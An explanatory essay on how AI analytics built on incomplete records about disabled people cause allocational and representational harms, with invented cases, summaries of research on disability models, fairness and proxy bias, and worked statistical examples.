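# How AI analytics built on incomplete information about disabled people misrepresent them and misallocate care and benefits

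## Disability, incomplete information and two kinds of harm

Hospitals, insurers and benefits agencies use software to sort information about disabled people and help decide what care, equipment or money they receive. That information is often incomplete. A file may contain a diagnosis but no account of how the person lives, and some disabled people have no file at all. Decisions based on such records can leave people without support they need, and the records can also misrepresent disabled people in general.

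In an invented case, Ruth has a spinal cord injury, uses a wheelchair and has applied to a local agency for help at home. Her file contains her diagnosis, the dates of her operations and a list of her medicines. Nobody has recorded that eleven steps lead to her front door, that her sister helps her wash and dress only on weekdays, or that she can cook if someone has left the pans within reach. A language model summarizes the file as "spinal cord injury, condition stable, no recent admissions." Every statement in the summary is true, but a caseworker with forty other files to read sees "stable" and approves two hours of help a week when Ruth needs fourteen.

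The language model in Ruth's case is an example of AI analytics, meaning software that processes information about people to make or inform a decision about them. The term covers machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases instead of following rules a person wrote, and much simpler software, such as a formula that adds up questionnaire answers and converts the total into weekly hours of care. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these behind-the-scenes uses with the accessibility tools that disabled people operate themselves, and points out that the people affected may not know that such software played a part. The paper also counts software that only informs a human decision, as the language model did in Ruth's case.

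A formula that adds up questionnaire answers can be grouped with a language model because both work from a person's file, and neither can take account of steps that nobody wrote down. The formula may score a blank as zero need, while the language model may produce a paragraph so fluent that the reader never notices the blank.

### Allocational and representational harm

Ruth has lost hours of care. This is an allocational (or "allocative") harm, in which a resource, service or opportunity is wrongly withheld or reduced. Her case may also involve a representational harm, in which a group is described or classified in a false, demeaning or erasing way. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction in 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of how computing researchers describe harm, credits the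 four with bringing allocative harm into discussions of machine learning.

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with allocation in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The idea of representational harm gave researchers a way to discuss systems that allocate nothing but still affect what people believe about a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more pictures of men than of women.

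Researchers agree less about who suffers a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues hold that it concerns the standing of a social group and so affects all its members, never just one individual. Rauh and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, define it as representing "someone" negatively or unfairly on the basis of identity, which would cover a single victim. On the group reading, one thin summary of Ruth's file is bad for her but is not yet a representational harm. It becomes part of one if the software regularly reduces wheelchair users to their diagnoses, so that caseworkers come to think of them as a medical type. An auditor would have to compare many summaries to establish that.

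Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that loose definitions have led to poor measurements, and they separate what a system puts out from the effect it has in the world. The harm, on their account, is the effect: the output further entrenches a social hierarchy. They distinguish three sorts of output that do this:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike everyone else, and treats the supposed trait as a mark of truly belonging. It need not be hostile, and Corvi and colleagues count glorifying portraits of disabled people as inspirations.
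- Demeaning output disempowers a group by stressing its difference, without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasure passes over differences that matter socially, or treats a group as if it did not exist.

Ruth's summary comes closest to erasure. The same paragraph would fit a wheelchair user with a step-free flat and a full-time assistant.

Misrepresenting people can lead to wrong decisions about them. Crawford has argued that representational harms often underlie allocative ones, a point that *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) repeats. In *Fairness in representation*, Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) formally defined two notions of stereotyping in the data that a model receives and showed how each can produce allocative harm. They tested their proposed corrections on synthetic data, so the work establishes a mechanism but not how often it operates. In Ruth's agency, caseworkers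 who have read hundreds of diagnosis-only summaries might come to assume that wheelchair users need medical follow-up and little else. Allocative harm can also lead to representational harm. Ruth's two hours enter the records as low use of services, and the next year someone reads low use as low need.

Either harm can also occur alone. Suppose the software describes Ruth, and everyone with her injury, as helpless, but her caseworker knows her, ignores the description and grants all fourteen hours. Ruth loses no hours, but other people will still read the description. Or suppose her file is thorough but out of date, and still lists her sister, who has since moved to another city. A formula deducts the sister's ten hours from Ruth's allowance. This is an allocational harm that doesn't stem from a false idea about wheelchair users. It could be fixed by correcting one line of her file, which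 would not be enough to undo a stereotype.

### Three models of disability

Whether Ruth's file is incomplete depends partly on how one understands disability. A surgeon might find nothing missing from it. Disability scholars call a general way of understanding disability a "model", which is unrelated to a statistical or AI model. Three of these models recur in the literature on AI.

The medical model treats disability as a condition of the person, established by diagnosis. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report from a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers, adds that the model relies on biomedical standards of a "normal" body and treats whatever falls outside them as pathological. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the medical model is still the prevailing working definition in disability policy, employment and medicine across much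 of the global North. It also suits databases, because a diagnosis fits easily into a coded field, and by its standard Ruth's file is nearly complete.

In the social model, disability arises from the interaction between a person and an environment with barriers. The steps disable Ruth, and a ramp would remove part of her disability without changing her spine. Someone using this model asks about barriers and about functional limitation, which means difficulty with an activity such as walking, washing or remembering, whatever its cause. The model took formal shape in the 1980s and now dominates much academic work, but agencies have found it hard to measure disability this way and often fall back on diagnoses. Some disability scholars also criticize the model. Whittaker and colleagues report the objection that a strict social model plays down the body, including the real difficulty of living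 with chronic pain.

The relational model, which Alison Kafer set out in 2013 as the "political/relational" model, holds that relationships, support, politics and shared identity shape disability. Under this model, the questions about Ruth concern her sister, the eligibility rules for paid help, and whether she knows other wheelchair users with whom she might press for different rules. When Newman-Griffis and colleagues built a framework for AI design around the three models, they knew of no AI technology explicitly based on this one.

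They also describe two people whom the models classify differently. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain but faces few obstacles in daily life because of suitable medication and good support. The other has severe arthritis and struggles in places that require a lot of moving around, but has no diagnosis that meets the official definition of disability. A program that searches files for qualifying diagnoses will count the person with chronic pain as disabled and miss the person with arthritis, who may then get no financial or practical help. A program that looks only at present difficulties will tend to do the reverse, which is also risky. If it treats good functioning as proof that someone needs no help, it could recommend withdrawing the medication and support that allow the person with chronic pain to manage. Of the models, the relational one draws attention to this dependence.

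The medical model has its uses, since a diagnosis helps in choosing a treatment. It causes trouble when people apply it without noticing that they have chosen a model. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reviews 76 publications and identifies 175 instances of harm, some from working systems and some theoretical. It lists uncritical use of the medical model as a harm in its own right because such use can amplify other harms and hide their effects.

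### Four forms of incomplete information

Information about disabled people can fall short in four ways, and one file may suffer from several of them.

Some disabled people do not appear in the data, or appear there as non-disabled. Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagine an agency that records kerb ramps and stair-only entrances only in the neighbourhoods of people who already receive disability benefits. Those records would not help the agency judge a new applicant, and they would mislead anyone who took them to describe all disabled people. A form can also cause disabled people to be recorded as non-disabled. Wang and colleagues quote a person whose form asked for a type of disability but had no option for depression, anxiety disorder or panic disorder. The person could continue only by falsely declaring that they had no disability.

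With **missing facts**, the data include the person but leave out important needs or surroundings, like Ruth's steps. Better software alone cannot make up for these gaps. Newman-Griffis and colleagues observe that if an agency's records contain nothing about homes, workplaces or helpers, developers cannot realistically build a system on the social or relational model until the agency changes what it collects.

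**Poor proxies.** A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as past spending on a patient in place of the patient's need. Almost all analytics use proxies, and some are good. A bad one does most damage when it becomes the target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. Suppose Ruth's agency trains a model on the hours of help that clients received last year. For a client like Ruth, who received two hours but needed fourteen, a prediction of two counts as perfectly accurate. Professional judgements can also be proxies. Physical therapy records may group patients by the intensity of treatment that a clinician thought would help them, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that developers often use such variables as targets. The model then learns to predict the clinician's opinion, including whatever view of disability shaped it.

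A file can contain many facts and still lack the disabled person's own account. Ruth might care less about help with washing than about getting down the steps in time for work, and a list of medicines would not show that. Newman-Griffis and colleagues write that decision-makers often discount or ignore what disabled people report, in favour of information from health professionals and government staff. They argue that disabled people can speak most directly and accurately about their own experience, though clinical records can still establish much else.

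The sensitivity of a question or a model is the share of people with a characteristic whom it correctly identifies. If 200 people in a district need help with washing and a questionnaire identifies 130 of them, its sensitivity is 65%, and it misses 70 people. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. Raising it usually means picking out more people, or more pieces of evidence, by mistake. Newman-Griffis and colleagues think this trade-off may be worthwhile in software that gathers evidence for a human reviewer of benefit claims, since a reviewer can discard an irrelevant page more easily than notice a missing one. Sensitivity also depends on who counts as having the characteristic. If the district had counted only people with a qualifying diagnosis, the same questionnaire might have had a much higher sensitivity.

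### How many people are disabled

The global estimate also depends on how disability is defined. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Global report on health equity for persons with disabilities* (2022) estimated that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, had a significant disability in 2021. WHO still gives that number on its *Disability and health* page.

WHO's *Disability* (2023) fact sheet describes disability as the result of an interaction between health conditions and a person's circumstances, including the environment. WHO's global estimate, however, counts only health conditions and impairments that typically last more than six months and that WHO associates with moderate or severe disability. WHO acknowledges this mismatch. It has a survey that takes the environment into account, but only 15 countries had carried it out by the time of the report, too few for a global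 estimate. WHO expects a count that included the environment to be much higher, because most surroundings contain more barriers than aids.

Counting only severe disability changes the figure just as much in the other direction, lowering it from 1.3 billion people to about 142 million, roughly one in nine of them. The estimated rate of disability is 21.2% in high-income countries and 12.8% in low-income ones. WHO attributes part of this gap to real differences in which conditions are common, and says underdiagnosis and underreporting may explain another part.

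For years the usual estimate of the share of the world's population with a disability was 15%, and it later moved to 16%. In an interview with Peter Torres Fremlin for the newsletter *Disability Debrief*, the statistician Jennifer Madans cautioned against reading this change as growth, because headline figures of this kind are not comparable. To look for a trend, WHO instead compared estimates for 2010 and 2021 from the same updated data. It found that the number of disabled people had risen by more than 270 million, which it attributed to larger and older populations and more long-term illness.

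## Conceptual studies: how a definition of disability shapes an AI system

A stricter definition of disability removed more than a billion people from WHO's global count. Within a single piece of software, the definition also affects which of Ruth's records the software reads, what it searches them for and what her caseworker sees. Researchers have mostly studied these effects by reasoning about imagined systems and collecting other people's accounts of harm. Such work can show how a definition might lead to a bad decision, but not how often that happens.

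### From a broad aim to a working system

The framework that Newman-Griffis and colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2023 starts before anyone writes code, when a team must turn a broad aim, such as helping assessors review benefit claims, into a task that software can perform. They call this step problem formulation and divide it into four elements: scope, data, use and operational definition. They argue that bias builds up through choices that can look neutral individually, rather than being inherent in AI, and that people can dispute those choices once someone has spelled them out.

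Scope has two parts. Operational scope is how specific or general the tool's task is. The task might be picking out the key facts in one clinical note or assembling years of physical therapy notes into a timeline. Application scope is the range of settings in which people will use the tool, from a single therapy clinic to every health and social service a person deals with. Application scope can grow after the design stage, for example if social workers start using a tool designed for physical therapists.

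Both parts depend on what the team considers relevant, which depends partly on how it defines disability. A team that follows the medical model might design the single-note tool to look for findings and treatments, and run it on primary care records. A team that follows the social model might look for barriers and functional limitations, and choose occupational therapy records. One that follows the relational model might look for people and services, and choose social work records. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add that the definition influences these choices but does not determine them.

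The next element is data. A team usually has to work with whatever a hospital or agency already collects, but the team's definition of disability heavily affects which of that data it selects. The framework includes three questions to ask first.

Records of kerb ramps and stairs are inadequate if they cover only the neighbourhoods of existing claimants. The agency would then record the steps Ruth faces only after she had qualified for benefits without that information.

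The content of a record depends on who wrote it and from what point of view. If only clinicians record Ruth's priorities, and they record only her answers to their questions, the file may list "safer transfers from bed to chair" and omit her wish to get to work on time. Clinical records tend to reflect a medical view of disability, while people's own reports more often deal with relationships and personal experience.

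The data used to build an AI system can stand in for different ideas of disability. A therapist's opinion of how intensive a treatment Ruth needs is a medical judgement, while a questionnaire item about her difficulty with activities around the home is closer to the social model. Either could serve equally well as the target the system is trained to predict. Developers who have never discussed what disability means can still adopt a definition of it by choosing one target over the other.

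The third element, use, covers who runs the tool, who acts on its output and what else affects the decision. For example, an analyst might use the tool to prepare a report for an official who also has to work within a quota or a fixed budget. Newman-Griffis and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility directly, but they expect it could help considerably with reviewing and bringing together the evidence for a claim.

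The operational definition specifies how the software gets from the data to its output. Developers put most of their effort into this element, although the earlier ones largely determine what it can achieve. They decide what each piece of data indicates about the matter of interest, what the tool should report, and how to get from one to the other. Suppose an occupational therapist has written that Ruth cooks for herself if her sister leaves the pans within reach. Software designed to find impairments might extract "limited reach". If it is designed to find barriers, it might extract "can cook; pans stored too high", and if it is designed to find support, "relies on sister for meals". All three are fair readings, but a caseworker who sees only one will not know about the others.

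### One wheelchair user, three definitions

Newman-Griffis and colleagues apply the framework to people with spinal cord injuries who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids. They imagine a case in which records are unusually rich because these people have access to many health and social services, many report on their own lives through questionnaires and similar tools, and some have sensors or cameras that capture their surroundings.

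There are two use cases. In the healthcare case, a tool searches everything on file for relevant outcomes and the evidence behind them, and presents the results to the disabled person and a clinician during a consultation, so that they can set priorities together. In the benefits case, a tool searches the same range of material for evidence of eligibility and presents it to an assessor, with links back to the original records. The purpose of each tool stays fixed while the definition of disability changes, and the records change with it:

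| Definition | Records selected to set healthcare priorities | Records selected to review a benefits claim |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Medical records; home sensors and wearable devices; the person's reports of physical or cognitive conditions | Medical records; application forms; expert assessments that the agency commissions |
| Social model | The person's reports of limitations and barriers; images, video and environmental sensors; infrastructure and safety reports; medical records; home sensors and wearable devices | Professional assessments of activity and participation; home and environmental sensors; medical records; the person's reports of limitations and barriers |
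| Relational model | Health and social services records; evidence from advocacy organizations; the person's reports of resources and support | Health and social services records; social work assessments; the person's reports of resources and support |

If Ruth's file were this full, each design might produce different results for her. In the consultation, the medical design would look for persistent or severe conditions and match what she says to objective signs of impairment. It might usefully report that her shoulder strength has fallen over six months, which fits her complaint of pain, and propose treatment. The social design might report eleven steps and no ramp, and suggest a ramp and a lower shelf for the pans. The relational design might report that nobody helps her at weekends and that a home-help service has twice turned her away. It could also put her in touch with other disabled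 people who have similar goals.

In the benefits case, the medical design would match her injury to the criteria in the regulations. The social design would connect her own account and professional reports to what she needs to function in daily life and at work. The relational design would compare the resources she has with those she needs and look for gaps that money could fill.

The designs also differ in what they recommend next. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the medical design might recommend more medical screening, the social design a functional assessment or more information from the applicant, and the relational design other programmes for her non-financial needs. If the steps at Ruth's front door are missing from her file, another scan will not reveal them. A tool built on the medical model could therefore keep adding to her file without ever obtaining the missing information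 that matters most to her claim.

The social and relational designs also carry risks. The social design relies partly on evidence from sensors and cameras in and around Ruth's home, which she may object to. The relational design could count her sister as an available resource and lower its estimate of how much paid help Ruth needs. An agency's choice between the designs may also be limited, because an agency that subscribes to the medical model and is paying for the software may refuse a tool that challenges that model.

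Under any of the definitions, developers must also decide how many irrelevant results to tolerate. They must weigh recall (or sensitivity), the share of relevant material that a tool finds, against precision, the share of what it finds that is relevant. Suppose 20 of the 400 pages in Ruth's file bear on her claim. A strict tool flags 13 pages, 12 of them relevant, which gives it a precision of 92% and a recall of 60%. A looser tool flags 60 pages, 19 of them relevant, which gives it a precision of 32% and a recall of 95%.

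With the generous tool, the assessor has to discard 41 useless pages, which might take half an hour. The strict tool leaves eight pages of evidence among the 387 it did not flag. The assessor has no reason to suspect they exist and could find them only by reading the whole file, which the tool was meant to make unnecessary. This is why Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest favouring recall when a human reviews the results. By contrast, when software automatically assembles a group of people for population health research, they suggest that including the wrong people may do more damage than missing some of the right ones.

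The argument assumes that the assessor has time to discard the useless pages. An assessor with forty files might skim 60 flagged pages and miss the important one. Recall also depends on what the developers count as relevant, so a system built on a medical definition of disability could reach 100% recall and still leave out a therapist's note about the steps.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues present these tools as speculative designs, and nobody has built them. The designs show that the same purpose and the same person's records can lead to very different reports. The researchers did not count how many agencies make such choices or follow applicants to see who lost support. The example also relies on detailed files. If a real file held little more than diagnosis codes and dates, all three designs might produce much the same thin summary. The example covers only mobility, and the paper leaves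 other kinds of disability to later research.

### Harms in the published literature

Wang and colleagues sorted the cases in their review using the taxonomy from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which draws on 172 earlier works and has five categories. The first two are representational and allocative harm. The third is quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some people than for others. In one reported case, a wheelchair user's face-recognition login recognized their cat, but recognized the user only when they got out of the chair and onto the floor. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy and of control over one's own life. Societal harms affect culture, politics and the economy.

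Wang and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for publications from 2019 to 2023 that contained the word "disability", a term for AI or algorithms, and either "harm" or "bias". They limited the search to selected venues on AI ethics, human-computer interaction and accessibility, then added a few sources from elsewhere, including reports by two nonprofit organizations. This gave them 423 publications. They excluded 150 that mentioned disability only nominally, 160 that paid little attention to algorithmic harm, 29 that focused on neither subject and 8 that lacked detail. Of the remaining 76, 72 came from ACM venues.

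The team searched these 76 papers for comments by disabled participants or researchers that linked an algorithmic system to disabled people's well-being. They found 175 instances and grouped them into 48 themes. The papers seldom named a category of harm, so the first author had to interpret each passage, and the team chose not to seek agreement on the labels. Other readers might have reached different totals.

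Not all of the 175 instances are real incidents. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each harm arose from a real-world system, a research prototype or a theoretical scenario, but they don't report how many came from each.

Only about 17 of the 175 instances (10%) were allocative. This is weak evidence that allocative harm is rare, because the chosen venues specialize in people's direct experience of technology. Wang and colleagues warn that this tilts the results towards harms that appear at the level of the individual user. A blind person knows when an app has misdescribed a photograph, but someone whose hours of care depend on a formula may never learn that it exists. Blind and visually impaired people appeared in 23 of the papers, more than any other group, while people with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities received much less attention.

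An earlier draft by Wang and colleagues is more explicit about what the search left out. They did not systematically search the main journals in disability studies, sociology or healthcare, and they excluded newspapers, blogs and databases of AI incidents. Those sources are likely to include accounts of hospitals and benefits agencies. The search term "disability" could also miss papers that refer only to Deaf people or to a particular diagnosis.

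Still, a few of the harms directly involve AI analytics. The draft describes lenders' models that treat correct capitalization as a sign of creditworthiness, which may count against people with dyslexia. It also describes software that transcribes medical appointments. A doctor whom patients trust can choose what to write down, but when software records every word, patients may tell the doctor less for fear that a misinterpreted remark could lose them their disability benefits.

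Incident databases provide real cases to compare with the imagined ones, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A11y Paradise's *Toward a taxonomy of negative outcomes from the use of AI-driven systems* summarizes a study that used these databases. The study counted six incidents in which exam-monitoring systems falsely accused disabled students, and found that 65% of the harmful systems remained in operation despite the documented harm. It classified outcomes, not root causes, so it cannot show how many of the incidents began with incomplete information.

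### Equal errors and just systems

Researchers who agree that these harms are possible disagree about the remedy. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, argues for testing whether a system treats disabled people worse and correcting it if so. Ruth's agency, for example, would compare the rate of wrongful denial for wheelchair users with the rate for other applicants. A wrongful denial occurs when someone who needs support and qualifies for it is refused it or has it cut. Trewin, who worked at IBM, cites as a precedent the company's response to research showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men. IBM balanced its training data and cut the disparity in its own system by an order of magnitude.

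Trewin also explains why this will be harder for disability. Disabled people differ so much that a dataset may include too few people with any particular disability for a model to learn from, and developers often discard unusual cases as noise. Many people also keep a disability private, with good reason. In one field experiment Trewin cites, job applications that disclosed a disability received 26% fewer positive responses from employers, even though the disability was unlikely to affect the work.

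A system can pass a fairness test for disabled people as a group and still treat some of them unfairly. In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and software picks 20 for interview. Selecting one disabled applicant would match their share of the pool. Five of the 50 use screen readers or magnifiers, and an online test that is not fully accessible slows them down. The software could reject all five for being slow and still pass the fairness test by selecting one of the other 45. An alternative is to check that similar applicants get similar results, which does not require knowing who is disabled. But someone has to define "similar", and if the definition includes speed on the online test, the software could still reject the same five people.

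Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, object that a system could pass such tests and remain unjust. One example is computer vision that diagnoses autism in children from facial expressions and repetitive behaviour. Developers train it on diagnosed children, among whom girls and ethnic minorities are underrepresented, so it may miss autism in children from these groups and keep them from support. More varied data might correct that, but support would still depend on a formal diagnosis, and patients' own accounts might count for even less if the machine were more accurate. Bennett and Keyes also question whether an earlier diagnosis always helps a child, given the stigma and harmful therapies that can follow.

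The best reply in defense of Trewin's position is that people need support under the current rules. A girl whom the software misses needs help before society rethinks psychiatric diagnosis, and unless someone compares groups, nobody may notice that the software misses girls more often than boys. Bennett and Keyes themselves call fairness "an improvement over inaction". Their paper gives agencies no test for whether they have become more just, whereas an outsider can check a gap in error rates and a court can understand it.

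The best reply from the other side is that developers measure accuracy against a label someone chose. A model trained to predict last year's hours of help could be equally accurate for wheelchair users and everyone else and still reproduce inadequate allowances. Recent efforts to improve AI for disabled people have used more representative data, joint design sessions and better testing. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Cripping AI* that relatively few of these efforts examine who sets a system's goals and who decides which labels are correct. Disabled people often supply data or comment on a finished product but have little say in the main decisions.

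Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, divides a principle of fair distribution into a measure, which is what to distribute, and a rule for distributing it. "Equal predictive accuracy" takes accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Researchers who treat it as a single idea may never ask whether accuracy was the right thing to equalize. Lundgard draws on a long philosophical dispute about the measure. John Rawls measured justice by resources, including rights and opportunities as well as money. Capability theorists such as Amartya Sen replied that people in different circumstances can do very different things with the same resources, and that Rawls's measure is therefore biased against disabled people. With fourteen hours of help, for example, Ruth might get to work if she has a ramp but be unable to leave home if she doesn't.

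Lundgard argues that the measures common in machine learning resemble measures of resources and are open to the same criticism. Measuring capabilities would bring in facts that accuracy leaves out, but it would be harder than counting hours, because judging what Ruth is able to do requires a good deal of information about her life and some agreement on which abilities matter. Lundgard proposes that communities settle such questions through a participatory and democratic process.

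The two sides overlap more in practice than in their language. Trewin defines disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and the available infrastructure, and wants disabled people involved in design. An agency could also question its labels first and then compare error rates. Neither paper tests its remedy on disabled people's data. The two sides would probably disagree about a system that makes equally few errors for everyone but serves a purpose that disabled people reject. Under Trewin's recommendations, its developers would publish their test results and the system's known limitations, whereas Bennett and Keyes allow for withholding it altogether.

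## Statistical theory: how missing information becomes error

Trewin recommends comparing error rates between groups, but gaps in the records can both cause wrong decisions and hide them from an auditor. This can happen because some needs are too rare for a model to learn, because the model's target is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, because categories are too coarse, or because nobody knows who belongs to the group.

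### Rare cases

In a hypothetical example, an agency has records of 10,000 past applicants for home care. Fifty of them, or 0.5%, use a ventilator and need someone with them overnight. The agency trains a model to predict who needs night support, and it predicts "no" for everyone. The model is right about 9,950 people and wrong about all 50 who need the support, so its accuracy is 99.5% and its sensitivity is zero. A model that correctly identified 30 of the 50 but wrongly identified 40 other people would have a lower accuracy, 99.4%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the first model.

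Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, describe a less extreme version. A model with few examples of a group tends to fall back on average trends. This protects it from overfitting, which means treating chance features of a small sample as general rules. Suppose clients need 10 hours of help a week on average, people with a certain condition need 40, and the model gives the general average as much weight as 20 real cases. If the agency has records of five people with the condition, the model predicts (5 × 40 + 20 × 10) ÷ 25 = 16 hours. With 500 such records, it predicts almost 39. Relying on the average is reasonable when there are only five records, since those people might be unusual, but if the agency allocates help by the prediction, people with the condition get 24 hours a week less than they need.

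That improvement depends on the 500 people being alike, which is unlikely given Trewin's point about how diverse disabled people are. One person can have several disabilities, and the effects can change over time. If the 500 people were split evenly among 100 combinations of impairments and equipment, the model would have only five relevant cases for each combination and would again rely mostly on the general average. Trewin expects some people to remain outliers however much data developers collect, and so also wants methods that recognize and handle unusual cases.

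### Poor proxies

Two hypothetical people, Lena and Omar, each need 40 hours of help a week. Their files list the same diagnosis and functional limitations and differ only in district. Last year Omar received 40 hours a week, but Lena received 24 because her rural district had no more staff available. Their agency trains a model on hours delivered, so the model predicts 24 hours for someone like Lena in her district, and the agency treats that prediction as her need.

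The agency then authorizes 24 hours, the care provider recruits enough staff for 24, and next year's records show 24 again. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes the data used to train the next version. The error can also grow. If sickness and vacancies limit the provider to 90% of authorized hours, Lena gets 21.6 hours in the first year. A model retrained on that figure authorizes 21.6 hours the next year, of which she gets about 19.4, and the year after she gets about 17.5. The provider can deliver fewer hours than the agency authorizes but not more, so nothing offsets the losses.

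More information can make the predictions worse. Without the district, the model cannot distinguish Lena from Omar and predicts the average, 32 hours, for both. The table compares the two models by mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, which penalizes large mistakes heavily:

| Model | Prediction for Omar | Prediction for Lena | Error against hours delivered | Error against hours needed |
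|---|---|---|---|---|
| With district | 40 | 24 | 0 | 128 |
| Without district | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

A developer who has only the delivered hours to test against will choose the model with the district, although it is twice as bad at predicting need. (The other model is hardly a solution, since it takes eight hours from Omar.)

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general result of this kind. If, among people who are alike in every other recorded respect, an extra fact is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true quantity, or the reverse, leaving it out will generally improve predictions of the true quantity. They also prove that extra facts do help when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to anything on file. If staff shortages occurred at random,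 for example, including Lena's district would do no harm. Developers usually cannot tell which case applies, because the true quantity is missing from their data.

Some proxies are much better than others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts homelessness, measured by later use of homelessness services. This measure leaves out people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, so the researchers counted service use over 12 months. The same measure would miss more people in a warmer place.

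### Medical spending as a proxy for health need

The best-known demonstration of a poor proxy concerns race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of health need.

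The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A fairness test comparing predicted costs with actual costs would therefore have shown little sign of a problem.

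The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the difference, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

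They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a developer comparing overall performance might have thought the choice unimportant. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on data from about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

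Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a version of the data with synthetic patients. They kept cost as the target but removed past spending and demographic details, cutting the number of predictors from 150 to 128. The smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tested.

In 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the software, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) examines a different formula, which sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans. These plans account for more than $450 billion in annual spending. It proposes two algorithms for fairer spending on minority populations, which Stanford HAI reports need not reduce overall predictive performance. In January 2026 the civil rights organization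 NAACP called for equity audits of healthcare AI, and DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) introduced the news with the 2019 study. The regulators' inquiry and these proposals do not establish that health systems have stopped using cost as a proxy.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not compare disabled with non-disabled patients, but the same mechanism could affect any group that receives less care than it needs, such as people who cannot get onto a clinic's examination table. Many disabled people do have high medical costs, so a model that predicts spending might rank them highly and still miss their need for something nobody has paid for, like help at home.

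### Coarse categories

Suppose three people need 20, 30 and 40 hours of help a week, and an assessment puts them all in a band that gets 30 hours. The average and the total budget are right, but one person gets ten hours too many and another gets ten too few. An audit that compared average need with average hours provided would find no error. Some home-care programmes in the United States have used bands to set hours.

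A model that receives only the band cannot do better than predicting 30 hours for everyone, even with three million cases. Statisticians call the remaining variation noise, but it may have ordinary causes. The person who needs 40 hours might live alone. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, treat noise as the effect of facts that nobody measured. They did not study care bands, but their reasoning suggests that recording who lives alone could separate these three people. If the instrument already records this and the formula discards it, the agency needs a different formula rather than new data.

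The errors may fall mainly on one group. If most of the wheelchair users in the band need 40 hours and most other people need 20 or 30, the band will underestimate the needs of wheelchair users as a group. Chen and colleagues prove that when the available facts leave more noise for one group than for another, even the best possible predictions from those facts will have unequal expected errors for the two groups. Without new information, developers could equalize the errors by making predictions worse for the better-served group, but this would not give anyone the hours they lack.

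A blank field can also put different people in the same category. Cross and colleagues imagine an emergency department that uses past diagnoses to decide who gets a bed first. One patient has never had heart failure, and another has, but the diagnosis is in a different hospital's records. Neither has a code for heart failure on file, so the algorithm gives both the lower risk. These blanks are not random, according to Cross and colleagues, because poorer patients are more likely to receive care from several institutions. Developers who discard incomplete records before training may therefore remove many of the people whose care is hardest to follow.

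### Hidden group membership

An auditor who wants to compare disabled people with everyone else has to know who is disabled. In an invented district, 10,000 people apply for a benefit that is open to disabled and non-disabled people alike. All of them need it and qualify, so every refusal is a wrongful denial. A survey question flags 920 of the 2,000 disabled applicants, a sensitivity of 46%, and flags nobody else. (The sensitivity of real survey questions varies widely.)

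| Applicants | Number | Rate of wrongful denial | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled and flagged | 920 | 15% | 138 |
| Disabled but missed | 1,080 | 43% | 464 |
| Not disabled | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |

The true gap follows from these numbers:

1. Disabled applicants received 138 + 464 = 602 wrongful denials, and 602 ÷ 2,000 = 30.1%.
2. For non-disabled applicants, the rate is 800 ÷ 8,000 = 10%.
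3. The gap is 30.1 − 10 = 20.1 percentage points.

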